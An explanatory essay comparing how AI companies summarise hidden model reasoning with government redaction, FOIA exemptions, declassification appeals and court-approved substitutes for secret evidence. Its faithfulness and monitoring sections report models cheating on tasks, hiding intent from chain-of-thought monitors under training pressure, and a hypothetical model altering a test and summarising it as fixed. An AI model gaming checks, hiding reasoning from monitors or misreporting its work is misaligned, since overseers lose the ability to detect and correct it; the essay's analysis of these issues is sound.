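# What redaction practice teaches about releasing summaries of hidden model reasoning

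## Hidden reasoning, reasoning summaries and redaction

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, hide these traces from users and show them a shorter reasoning summary instead. Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at a diagnosis or a piece of code has only the summary and cannot compare it with the original trace.

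Governments have released edited or summarized versions of secret files for much longer than AI companies have done so with hidden reasoning, which began only in 2024. A ministry may publish a file with lines blacked out, give a court a short statement of its contents, or issue a summary to the public. Someone who has read the whole file decides what everyone else will see, and readers must trust the result unless a third party can look at both versions. Judges, archivists and inspectors have developed rules for this, some of which have publicly failed.

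### From trace to summary

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Writing out intermediate results therefore helps, because the model can build on them. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, traces the idea to a 2022 paper in which scores on some mathematics tests rose by as much as 340% when the words "Let's think step by step" were added to prompts.

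With its o1 model, OpenAI turned this prompting trick into a training method using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, that the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one failed. A trace therefore contains a lot of material that never reaches the answer, including failed approaches.

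Hidden reasoning can also be long. In its current developer guide, OpenAI says that models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. In a sample response from Google's *Gemini thinking*, the equivalent guide for Gemini, even a small problem took 297 tokens of reasoning for 171 tokens of output.

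A summariser model then reads the trace and writes a shorter version of it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, the summariser is a different model from the one the customer is using, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. The reader gets the summary in pieces while the reasoning is still going on, so no one can review it first. The comparison with government is already loose here, since a person normally reviews a document before it is declassified.

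The customer's software then receives the answer, the summary if enabled, a count of the reasoning tokens, and often an encrypted copy of the trace. A model that pauses to consult a database needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes, so the customer's software stores the encrypted copy and sends it back with the next request. The customer then holds the full trace in a form designed so that only the company can read it.

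OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The answer is six words long, while the summary runs to more than seventy. The summary is written in the first person. It describes the question as straightforward and includes an account of considering a hint of Parisian charm before settling on a direct reply. A reader could easily mistake this for the trace itself, and cannot check whether the trace contained anything about charm.

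### What each company shows

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the day it released the model, 12 September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a summary, while developers using the API (the interface through which other programs call the model) saw no reasoning at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed users the complete traces of its R1 model, and the feature proved popular. Google and Anthropic also showed full traces at first, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but both switched to summaries in 2025. Anthropic made the switch with its Claude 4 models and told customers who needed the complete text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team.

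Anthropic's change caused some confusion. When it released Claude 4, the company wrote that a smaller model summarised only the longest traces, about 5% of all traces, and that users saw the rest in full. Later system cards (the technical reports that accompany a new model) dropped this statement. In an online discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, experienced users argued over whether the text on their screens was the model's reasoning or a paraphrase of it, and they could not settle the question from how the text looked. According to Anthropic's current guide, users always see a summary, and no display setting returns the raw trace.

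The three companies' present rules for developers differ mainly in the details.

| Company | Summary shown by default? | How a developer gets one | What the company tells developers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | By asking for it in the request; for the latest models the developer's organisation may first have to complete a verification process | Summarisers come in settings such as "concise" and "detailed", which vary by model |
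| Anthropic | No on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2; yes on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | By changing one setting | A different model writes it and preserves the "key ideas" |
| Google | No | By changing one setting | It offers insight into the model's internal reasoning |

A program that calls one of the newest models gets no readable account of the model's reasoning unless the program's developer requests a summary. The developer also decides whether to show that summary to users. A patient using a medical app built on such a model may never learn that a summary was available.

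Requesting a summary does not guarantee one either. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone replying for the company confirmed that o3 sometimes left out a requested summary, particularly when the request also gave the model tools. Google warns that simple requests may produce no summary.

Two other Anthropic practices resemble government secrecy more closely. When its safety systems flag part of a trace, the API may return a "redacted" block, which shows that something is there but contains no readable text. On several recent models, an attempt to get the reasoning written out in the answer may also receive a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI's API discards the encrypted copies of the reasoning when a customer moves the conversation to another family of models or another organisation, which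 the company describes as one of its safeguards against distillation.

### Why companies hide traces

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities cheaply. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and faster versions, but they object to outsiders doing it without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models, calls reasoning traces a prime target in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on the practice. Traces let a student trained on a thousand physics problems imitate the steps that led to each answer as well as the answer itself.

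The forum presents this as a safety problem, because the copier can take a model's abilities without its safeguards. The concern is fair, but the companies also have money at stake. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons in 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training on work it had paid for. Anthropic's stated reason for summarising is "preventing misuse", which could cover either motive. Both motives lead to the same policy, so an outsider cannot tell from the policy alone which one counts for more.

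Traces may also contain material that nobody should publish. OpenAI did not want to show users what it called an unaligned chain of thought, meaning text that it had not trained the model to keep within its content rules. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found private data in traces, as well as hazardous information in cases where the model had refused the request in its visible answer. Officials who redact documents would find this reason for withholding traces the most familiar.

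A third argument concerns the trace's value as evidence and has no close counterpart in government. In 2024, OpenAI hoped to read traces for signs that a model was manipulating its users, and argued that this would work only if it did not train the trace to please anyone. Later research gave the argument some support. In a study of a model of the same class as o1, OpenAI found that models often state their intentions openly in the trace, for example writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and that a second language model reading the trace could flag the misbehaviour. But when training directly penalised bad thoughts, models could learn to leave the intention out of the trace and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) added that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

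This finding supports secrecy less than it might seem, because showing a trace to users does not train the model. A company could publish every trace and still refuse to train on users' reactions. OpenAI's argument depends on the prediction that once customers can read the ugly passages and complain about them, the developer will give in and train the model to stop producing them. That is plausible, but OpenAI's experiments tested only the effects of such training, not whether publishing traces would lead a developer to do it.

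If the prediction is right, it is also a reason to trust the summaries less. A company that hides the trace is still under pressure to look good in the text that customers read, and it can train a summariser to be tactful without changing the reasoning model. Hiding the trace may keep it candid for the company's own monitors but leave the public with a less candid summary.

OpenAI also listed user experience among its reasons. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, reveal their traces. The developer's essay *What Is Reasoning* describes these traces as long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. That justifies offering a summary, but it does not explain why the full text should be unavailable to someone prepared to read it.

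### The case against hiding

The first complaint came on the day OpenAI released o1, when Willison (2024) objected in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he would pay for reasoning tokens he could not see. He wrote that, for a developer, running a complex prompt without being able to see key details of how it was handled felt like "a big step backwards".

All three companies still charge for the full trace, however long the summary is and even if the customer doesn't receive one. Anthropic tells developers that the number of tokens on the bill will not match the number they can see. OpenAI warns that a model can reach its token limit while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for a response with no visible text. Customers can see from the bill how much reasoning the model did, but they have no way to judge its quality.

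*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* is less concerned with money than with people who rely on these models to advise patients or prepare legal cases, and who may need to know how the model reached a conclusion. Google's *Gemini thinking*, in the edition written for an older interface, similarly advises developers who get a disappointing answer to analyse the summary carefully to see how the model arrived at its conclusion. This advice is sound only if the summary reports the trace accurately. When the essay appeared in June 2025, its authors knew of no tool for assessing that, but researchers have since begun to measure the differences between summaries and traces.

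The essay proposes graduated access rather than making every trace public. Businesses that use AI in critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would be able to audit decision processes. This would address much of the complaint while keeping traces away from most would-be copiers. It would not satisfy Willison, an individual developer who wanted to inspect his own prompts.

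### Redaction, substitution and summary

Different ways of releasing part of a secret let the reader notice different things. Suppose an intelligence memo reads: "Source K, a clerk at the port, reports two arms shipments in March, but he has been wrong before."

Redaction removes or covers parts of the text and leaves the rest unchanged. The public version might have a black bar over the clerk's code name and job, followed by the original words about the shipments and his record. The reader knows something is missing and roughly how much.

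Substitution, used mainly in court, replaces secret material with a new statement. For example, the defence might read that a person with access to the port reported two shipments and had given inaccurate reports in the past. Both sides know that the statement is a substitute, and they can argue before a judge about whether it is a fair one.

A summary follows the original less closely than either. "Reporting indicates two arms shipments in March" is short, readable and safe for the clerk, but it omits the warning about his reliability and gives no sign that there was one. Reasoning summaries are in this category. Anthropic's redacted blocks are the exception, since they mark where text is missing.

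### Two kinds of faithfulness

A summary can mislead because it misrepresents the trace or because the trace itself is misleading. Summary faithfulness is how accurately the summary reflects the trace, including any doubts and omissions in it. Trace faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects what produced the answer.

A model that cannot find the bug in a program might change the test so that the program passes. If the trace reads "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test" and the summary reads "Resolved the failing test", the trace is faithful but the summary is not. If the trace instead describes a successful repair that never happened, and the summary condenses it accurately, the summary is faithful but the trace is not. The user is equally deceived in both cases, but comparing the summary with the trace would reveal the deception only in the first.

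In 2024, OpenAI made its hopes for monitoring conditional on this second property, writing that the trace would be a window on the model "assuming it is faithful and legible". No rule about releasing summaries can make that assumption true. The same limit applies in government, where an official can summarise an intelligence report with perfect accuracy and still spread its errors. Redaction practice can therefore help AI companies write faithful summaries and give outsiders enough access to investigate whether the trace itself is faithful.

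### Three tests for a release

Whether the releasing body is a ministry or an AI company, one can ask three things of what it puts out.

- **Is it true to its source?** The release should carry over the doubts and qualifications as well as the conclusions, and should not hide the fact that material is missing.
- **Is it safe?** It should hold back what there is good reason to protect, even from a determined reader who combines it with other information.
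- **Can anyone check it?** Someone outside the releasing body should be able to compare the release with the original and report a mismatch.

These demands conflict. Publishing the raw trace would meet the first and third, but the companies say it would fail the second. The empty field that Anthropic's newer models return by default meets the second but fails the first, because it tells the reader nothing. A reasoning summary is meant to meet the first two, but ordinary customers can't check it against the trace. Someone else could check it for them, as a judge does when comparing a secret file with its substitute for a defendant who will see only the substitute.

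## How the United States decides what to release from a secret document

Suppose an American intelligence officer really wrote the memo about Source K, and a historian now wants a copy. The memo attributes a report of two arms shipments to a clerk at the port and warns that he has been wrong before. The historian can request it in two ways. If the agency refuses, she can take the matter to a judge or to a panel of officials from several agencies. If that fails, she can wait, because secrecy normally lapses after 25 years.

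### What makes the memo secret

The rules for classifying national security information come mainly from presidential orders, currently Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that the official can identify or describe. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified.

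This harm test is less strict than it sounds. The official must be able to describe the damage but doesn't have to write the description down, because the reason marked on the document can just cite a category. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague. She notes that the State Department may clear a document for release and the CIA may then overrule it.

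The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment, or restrain competition. An agency therefore cannot lawfully classify the second half of the memo just because it would be embarrassed to have relied on a clerk with a poor record. AI companies have no such list of forbidden reasons, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding reasoning traces.

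The agency must mark which portions of the memo are classified and at what level. An analyst who later summarises the memo must carry those markings over to the summary and, if it draws on several sources, list the sources. A summary of secret material is therefore secret too until an authorised official decides otherwise. An AI company's summariser produces text for immediate release, without any such decision.

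The National Security Council began overhauling these rules in 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office, which is part of the National Archives and supervises classification, was still issuing instructions under Obama's order in August 2026.

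### The request and the exemptions

The historian's first option is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, under which anyone may request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The first exemption, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, covers material that an executive order allows officials to keep secret and that is "in fact properly classified" under that order. In principle, then, a "Secret" stamp is not enough to justify withholding a record. The agency would probably also cite Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, to withhold Source K's identity.

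Four of the nine exemptions roughly match the reasons for hiding reasoning traces.

| Exemption | What it protects | Closest reason for hiding a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | Hazardous information in the trace |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Distillation by competitors |
| 5 | Internal deliberation and other legally privileged material | Keeping the trace candid for the company's monitors |
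| 6 | Personal privacy | Private data in the trace |

Before 2016, an agency could lawfully withhold a harmless record if it fitted an exemption. Congress then added a foreseeable-harm rule, which lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied the rule to FBI records about agents who had posed as journalists. The court rejected generic statements that disclosure might discourage frank discussion, and required the FBI to link a specific harm to the specific material it withheld.

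The 2016 rule adds little for the port memo, because classification already requires expected damage. It matters more for internal drafts. It has no effect where a separate statute forbids release, and agencies sometimes seek such statutes. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed legislation that would let the defense secretary withhold some sensitive but unclassified records (CBS News, *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*).

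Even if part of the memo is exempt, the agency must release every other part that it can reasonably separate. It must also show how much it removed and under which exemption, unless showing this would cause the harm that the exemption is meant to prevent. The historian should therefore get the sentence with the code name and the job blacked out and the warning intact.

The agency might object that only a few people at the port could have known about the shipments, so the report itself points to the clerk. It might also argue that details that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Courts accept that exempt and non-exempt text can be too entangled to separate, but the agency has to explain why the text in question can't be separated.

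Only part of this rule applies to reasoning traces. A company could cut a customer's address or a dangerous recipe from a trace and release the rest. That wouldn't prevent distillation, because someone copying the model wants the ordinary reasoning steps, which make up most of the text. If the company withheld those steps too, there might be little left to release.

### An index of what is missing

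If the historian sues, she has to argue about words she has never seen. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had this problem when he asked for the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The government claimed exemptions for the documents as a whole, which left the judge to search them for anything releasable. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the appeals court in Washington required the government to provide an itemised justification that tied each claimed exemption to the text it covered. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index, and it is the best-known form of redaction log.

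In an entry for the port memo, the agency might give the memo's date and length and say that it removed a human source's code name and occupation under Exemptions 1 and 3 because local authorities could use them to find him. The historian still could not see the text, but she could dispute the agency's reason by replying that the clerk died years ago or that a minister has already named him. Anthropic's redacted blocks are less useful for this because they mark a gap in the trace without an itemised explanation.

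Sometimes even an index would reveal too much. In the 1970s the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop news organisations from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976) the same appeals court accepted that such an answer might be acceptable, but required the agency to justify it publicly in as much detail as it could before asking a judge to consider secret evidence.

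Obama's order permits this "Glomar response" when the existence of the records is itself classified. In the historian's case, admitting to any memo from that port might reveal that the agency had someone there. The agency also has to give the same reply to similar requests when it has no records, because otherwise the reply would reveal that records exist. Official disclosures can make the response invalid. In 2013 the appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny having any records about drone strikes, because the President and other officials had already discussed the strikes in public.

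A missing reasoning summary may look similar to a Glomar response, but it is harder to interpret because it can have several innocent causes. A requester who receives a Glomar response at least knows that the agency is deliberately refusing to answer, and she can challenge the refusal.

### What a judge can do

In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges in these cases could not question the decision to classify a document. Congress reversed that the next year, over President Ford's veto. A judge may now read the original in private, a procedure called in camera review, and check the redactions against it. The judge must decide independently whether the exemption applies, and the agency has to prove that it does.

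Judges don't have to look at the document, however, and in national security cases they often don't. They give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn statement and generally ask whether its prediction of harm is logical or plausible. If the statement is reasonably specific and nothing in the record contradicts it, the agency usually wins.

The government defends this deference by arguing that courts are poorly placed to judge harm. A job title in the memo looks ordinary to a judge, but an intelligence officer may know that only two clerks work at that port and that the police already suspect one of them. Wrongly withholding a document is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a court can order its release later but can't take back a name that a hostile government has learned.

 

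The argument supports having an expert second reader. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision with the agency that wants to keep the secret. The United States has a panel of such readers, whose record covers almost thirty years.

### The appeals panel

The historian's other option is mandatory declassification review. She describes the memo precisely enough for the agency to find it, and the agency must reconsider whether the memo still meets the standard for secrecy. If the agency refuses her request and then her internal appeal, she can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. She can also do so if the agency takes more than a year to decide the request or more than 180 days to decide the internal appeal.

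The panel's six senior officials represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the President's National Security Advisor. The CIA may add a voting member when a case involves its own information. The panel decides by majority vote, so an agency can't block the release of its own document by voting against it. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the decisions bind the whole government, and agencies can appeal only to the President.

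The figures below come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and the oversight office's report for 2024.

| Period | Documents decided | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Kept classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
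| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Over the long run, the panel released more material from three in four documents. This rate does not show how often agencies wrongly classify information, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal. A few experienced researchers also account for many of the cases, a pattern that LLRX's *Unlocking History* describes too. Three people received decisions on 412 documents between 2015 and 2019.

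Secrets also become less sensitive while an appeal is pending. In fiscal year 2024 the panel fully declassified a set of papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961, which the government had withheld in full. The appeal's number dates from 2014. Some reversals may reflect time passing more than a bad original decision. Even so, the officials who overruled the agencies had security clearances and relevant experience, so the argument about inexpert judges does not apply to them.

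The panel's main weakness is that it is slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019 and still exceeded 1,200 in August 2026. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 without a ruling. At that pace it would need about twenty years to clear the backlog, even with no new appeals.

More than half of the cases waiting before the panel are there because an agency missed a deadline. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), the panel can send these cases back to the agency. This may clear some cases, but it gives the late agency another year for an initial decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal.

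The notice also requires agencies to update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings. This addresses an older complaint in Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), which praised the panel as a corrective but found that its example had made no appreciable difference to the practices of some agencies. Because the panel corrects one document at a time, it can't do much about classification habits that affect millions of documents.

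### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

Nobody has a reliable figure for overclassification, which means classifying information that doesn't need to be secret. The government's last count of classification decisions, for fiscal year 2017, was 58,501 original decisions, in which an official classifies information for the first time, and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone copies, extracts or summarises information that is already secret. Harper writes that the oversight office then stopped reporting totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

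The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* counted 351,150 original classification decisions and about 15.3 million derivative ones. Over the next 13 years, original decisions fell by more than 80% while derivative decisions roughly tripled. The number of officials with the power to classify also fell, from 4,007 in 2004 to 1,661 in 2024. Most secrecy now comes from people reusing secret material, although better technology for copying and emailing it probably explains much of the increase in derivative decisions.

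In fiscal year 2024, the oversight office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing source list in a document that drew on several sources, which makes it harder for a later reviewer to work out why a summary is secret. The errors were often in labelling, so the 34% is not an overclassification rate. The office also found faults in eight of the nine classification guides it reviewed. Three of them lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much to the user's judgment.

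### After 25 years

Classified records of permanent historical value, such as the memo, become public on 31 December of their twenty-fifth year if nobody releases them earlier. This happens whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless an agency obtains an exemption. To get one, the agency must show that the expected harm is clear and demonstrable, which is a stricter test than the original classifier had to meet.

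The first exemption on the list protects the identity of a human source, and it can last beyond 50 years. The historian might therefore read about the shipments and the clerk's mistakes after 25 years but never learn his name, which seems sensible. In practice the release may take longer, because the National Archives generally has to send other agencies' secrets back to them for review.

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, condensed three years of the President's daily intelligence briefings on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan into a 7,000-word summary. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) complained that the summary was still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's stated wishes. The board advises the President and Congress but can't declassify anything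 itself.

Congress had already directed the intelligence agencies to declassify information about the attacks as appropriate, in a law for fiscal year 2022 described in the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The board was still pressing for a review of the summary in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), posted on 1 September. At its meeting later that month, the board discussed the public release of commission records and the next steps, according to *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026*.

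The agencies did not consider the briefings safe to publish even after they were condensed, and the people who wrote the summary had no power to release it. An AI company can decide in seconds both whether a summary is safe to publish and whether to release it. This is far more convenient for readers, but it means nobody with a different interest has looked at the summary.

### Drafts, candour and model reasoning

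Suppose the historian also asks for a draft in which a junior official used the port memo to recommend intercepting the next ship, an idea the official's superiors rejected. The agency could invoke Exemption 5, which includes a privilege for internal deliberation. To qualify, the draft must have been written before a decision and been part of the discussion leading to it. The theory is that officials will give worse advice if they expect all their tentative thoughts to become public.

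The Supreme Court read the privilege broadly in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). Government biologists had drafted opinions finding that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water would endanger protected species. Their superiors did not adopt the drafts, the environmental regulator revised the rule, and the final opinion found no such danger. The court ruled 7–2 that the government could withhold the drafts. A reasoning trace can likewise contain a conclusion that differs from the final answer, and readers may want the trace for that reason.

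OpenAI's argument that hiding traces keeps them candid looks much like the argument for this privilege. The mechanism is different, because a civil servant can become more guarded as soon as she expects strangers to read her drafts, while a model stays the same until its developer changes it.

The difference isn't absolute, because a model may learn from its instructions or training text that people read reasoning traces, and may write with those readers in mind. But hiding the traces from customers would still leave the company's own monitors reading them.

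The privilege also has limits that a blanket policy of hiding traces lacks. Agencies must generally release factual material that they can separate from the advice. They lose the protection when they adopt a draft's reasoning, and Congress ended it for records at least 25 years old when requested. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm their deliberations. By analogy, a company might withhold a model's tentative judgments but release the test results and calculations in the trace, although it could still object to releasing them because of distillation.

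A company could also produce better evidence that disclosure causes harm than most government agencies can. Officials can rarely show how much franker a memo would have been if its author had expected it to stay secret. Google and Anthropic both showed customers full reasoning traces before switching to summaries, so they could report whether complaints about those traces ever led them to change how they trained their models.

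## Summaries that stand in for secret evidence in court

Suppose American prosecutors charge the owner of a shipping firm with sending the two consignments of arms described in the port memo. The memo identifies its informant and includes a warning that he has been wrong before, and either fact might help the owner's defence. If the government won't let the owner see the memo, a judge has to decide whether a summary would be good enough for a fair trial.

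### The American procedure

Before 1980, a defendant who knew government secrets could threaten to reveal them in court, and prosecutors might drop the charges to keep them secret. Lawyers called this graymail. Noble (1992) explains in *The Independent Counsel Versus the Attorney General* that officials who had worked with secrets were best placed to make this threat. Some defendants made it whether or not the secrets mattered to their case, while others needed them for their defense.

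The U.S. Congress passed the *Classified Information Procedures Act* in 1980 so that judges could tell these cases apart before trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, courts have read the act as a set of procedures that creates no new privileges for either side.

The Act first matters when prosecutors hand over documents to the defence. With the judge's permission, the government may delete items from a secret document, replace it with a summary, or admit the relevant facts that the document would tend to prove. In the arms case, the government might give the owner a redacted memo or a short summary of it, or admit that its informant had given inaccurate reports. The admission reveals least about the memo but might help the owner most, because prosecutors could hardly then call the informant reliable.

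The judge may let the government make this request in writing without showing it to the defence. If the judge grants the request, the court keeps the government's statement under seal in case of an appeal.

The Act has further steps for a defendant who wants to use secret information at trial.

1. The defendant notifies the court and the prosecution in advance, with a brief description of the information. If he doesn't, the judge may bar him from using it.
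2. The government may ask for a hearing, which takes place in private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might reveal secrets. The judge decides which items are relevant and admissible, and gives written reasons for each.
3. For any item that the judge allows, the government may propose a summary or an admission instead.
4. Under section 6(c), the judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the secret itself would.
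5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the charges, unless a lesser remedy would serve justice better. The judge could drop some of the charges, for example, or decide a disputed point against the government.

The government can appeal before any such penalty takes effect. If it loses, it can still avoid the penalty by withdrawing its objection and letting the defendant use the information.

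### What the reader can do with it

Under section 6(c), the judge must compare what the defendant could do with the summary and what he could do with the original. Suppose the shipowner spent all of March in hospital. A summary that gives the month of the shipments lets him use that alibi, and he doesn't need the clerk's name. If his defence is that a clerk he once sacked invented the story, the same summary, though accurate, is useless to him because it omits the name.

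The defendant can't insist on a substitute that exactly matches the secret evidence. The committee that settled the Act's final text wrote that "precise, concrete equivalence is not intended" and that the defendant's loss of insignificant tactical advantages should not rule out a substitute. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on this passage in *United States v. Moussaoui* (2004). In *U.S. v. Libby*, the prosecution of a former White House official, the trial judge wrote that a substitute need not take the form the defendant would prefer.

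Accuracy is therefore not enough for a reasoning summary. Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the trace, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. A pharmacist may need to know whether the model accounted for a patient's kidney disease when it suggested a dose. A summary that omits this could satisfy a curious reader but be useless to the pharmacist.

Courts have an advantage over AI companies because they judge each substitute for secret evidence with one defendant in mind, and they know something about that defendant's case. AI companies produce summaries for millions of readers. A user's question gives some idea of what they need, but often doesn't reveal what they will do with the answer.

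### A substitute that ended a prosecution

Joseph Fernandez headed the CIA's station in Costa Rica in the 1980s. Brown University's *Joseph Fernandez* describes his work with Oliver North, a White House aide who ran an aid network for Nicaragua's Contra rebels. Lawrence Walsh, an independent prosecutor, charged Fernandez with obstructing an official inquiry and making false statements.

Fernandez's lawyers wanted to identify three CIA programmes in Costa Rica and the locations of three CIA facilities in Latin America. Prosecutors offered to replace the locations with numbers and to drop parts of one charge, but Judge Claude Hilton refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Issues Delay Ex-CIA Man’s Trial*. Numbers would have kept the locations secret, but jurors would have learned very little from them about what the CIA was doing around Fernandez when he acted.

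Attorney General Richard Thornburgh then prohibited disclosure, and in November 1989 Hilton dismissed all the charges, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran-Contra Case Against Key CIA Official Dismissed* (1989). No Attorney General had ended a trial this way under the Act before. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 1990, finding that the substitutes "fell far short" of giving the jury the information that Hilton had already ruled essential to the defence.

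Under the Act, if a summary is inadequate, the government must either disclose more or risk losing its case. AI companies face no comparable choice when a reasoning summary omits what a customer needed, because the company keeps the trace secret and still charges for it.

But the penalty works only if whoever controls the secret wants the case to succeed. Walsh wanted to try Fernandez and complained about "fictional secrets", but Thornburgh decided whether to withhold them. Noble, who had represented the Justice Department in the dispute, warned that this arrangement could let the executive branch decide whether one of its own officials stood trial. He proposed that an independent lawyer publish an opinion on whether disclosure would endanger national security. The Attorney General could ignore the opinion, but would have to do so publicly.

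### Moussaoui and the missing witnesses

Zacarias Moussaoui was in custody when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracies connected to the attacks and sought the death penalty. He argued in his defence that he belonged to al-Qaeda but had been preparing for a later operation.

American forces and their allies had since captured three al-Qaeda members whose statements partly supported him. The court called them Witnesses A, B and C. Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered the government to let the defence question them by video. The government refused, arguing that any interruption would damage its efforts to get intelligence from them, and offered the jury written statements instead.

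These statements were several steps removed from the witnesses. Officials recorded the witnesses' answers in reports for the military and intelligence agencies. The government then compiled excerpts about Moussaoui and the attacks into summaries for the defence, and used those summaries to write the proposed statements.

Brinkema was "impressed with the accuracy" of the summaries, but she rejected the statements based on them. The statement for Witness A left out remarks that helped Moussaoui and added at least one incriminating inference that the witness had not made. The statements also didn't disclose that they combined remarks made over several months. She distrusted the original reports as well, partly because they had no quotation marks, so nobody could tell which words were the witness's own. Readers of OpenAI's sample summary about Paris also can't tell which words come from the model's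 original reasoning.

The 1980 Act did not strictly apply to these witnesses, but the Fourth Circuit borrowed its test. The court agreed with Brinkema that the proposed statements were inadequate, but not that an adequate substitute was impossible. It reasoned that the reports were reliable enough to use because the officials who wrote them badly needed accurate information to prevent further attacks. It then set conditions for new statements.

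- The defence chooses passages from the summaries, the government may object, and the judge compiles the result.
- The statements keep the exact wording of the summaries as far as possible.
- The government may add a passage only to explain or clarify what the defence has chosen. If a selection made a witness sound more senior in al-Qaeda than he was, the government could restore the words that corrected this, but it could not add an unrelated incriminating remark.
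- Only the defence may put the statements before the jury.
- The judge tells the jury how the statements came about, including that they cover weeks or months and that the prosecution team had some input into the process.

Most of these conditions address specific faults that Brinkema had found. Keeping the original wording makes it harder to slip in an inference, and helpful remarks are less likely to be left out when the defence chooses. The government kept some control because the judge could still change names and places for security reasons.

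The condition about the prosecution's input has a less reassuring history. In April 2004, the court first ruled in the belief that prosecutors had played no part in the process. The government corrected this in a letter three weeks later. Despite having access to classified papers, the judges had misunderstood how the evidence came about, and they learned of their mistake only because the government told them.

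Moussaoui later pleaded guilty while still denying any part in the September 11 attacks, and a jury chose life imprisonment over death (*National Security Trials*, 2013). Because of the plea, no jury had to decide his guilt using written statements in place of the witnesses.

### The British gist

British courts dealt with a similar problem outside criminal trials. A 2005 law let the Home Secretary impose a control order, which restricted a terrorism suspect's daily life without convicting him. If the suspect challenged the order, the government could show the judge secret evidence, known as closed material, that the suspect would never see.

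A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, saw this material and argued on the suspect's behalf. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, the senior judge Sir Anthony Clarke said that special advocates could test the evidence, ask for more documents and press for "gisting", or giving the suspect a summary of the secret case. But they could take instructions from the suspect only before they saw the closed material.

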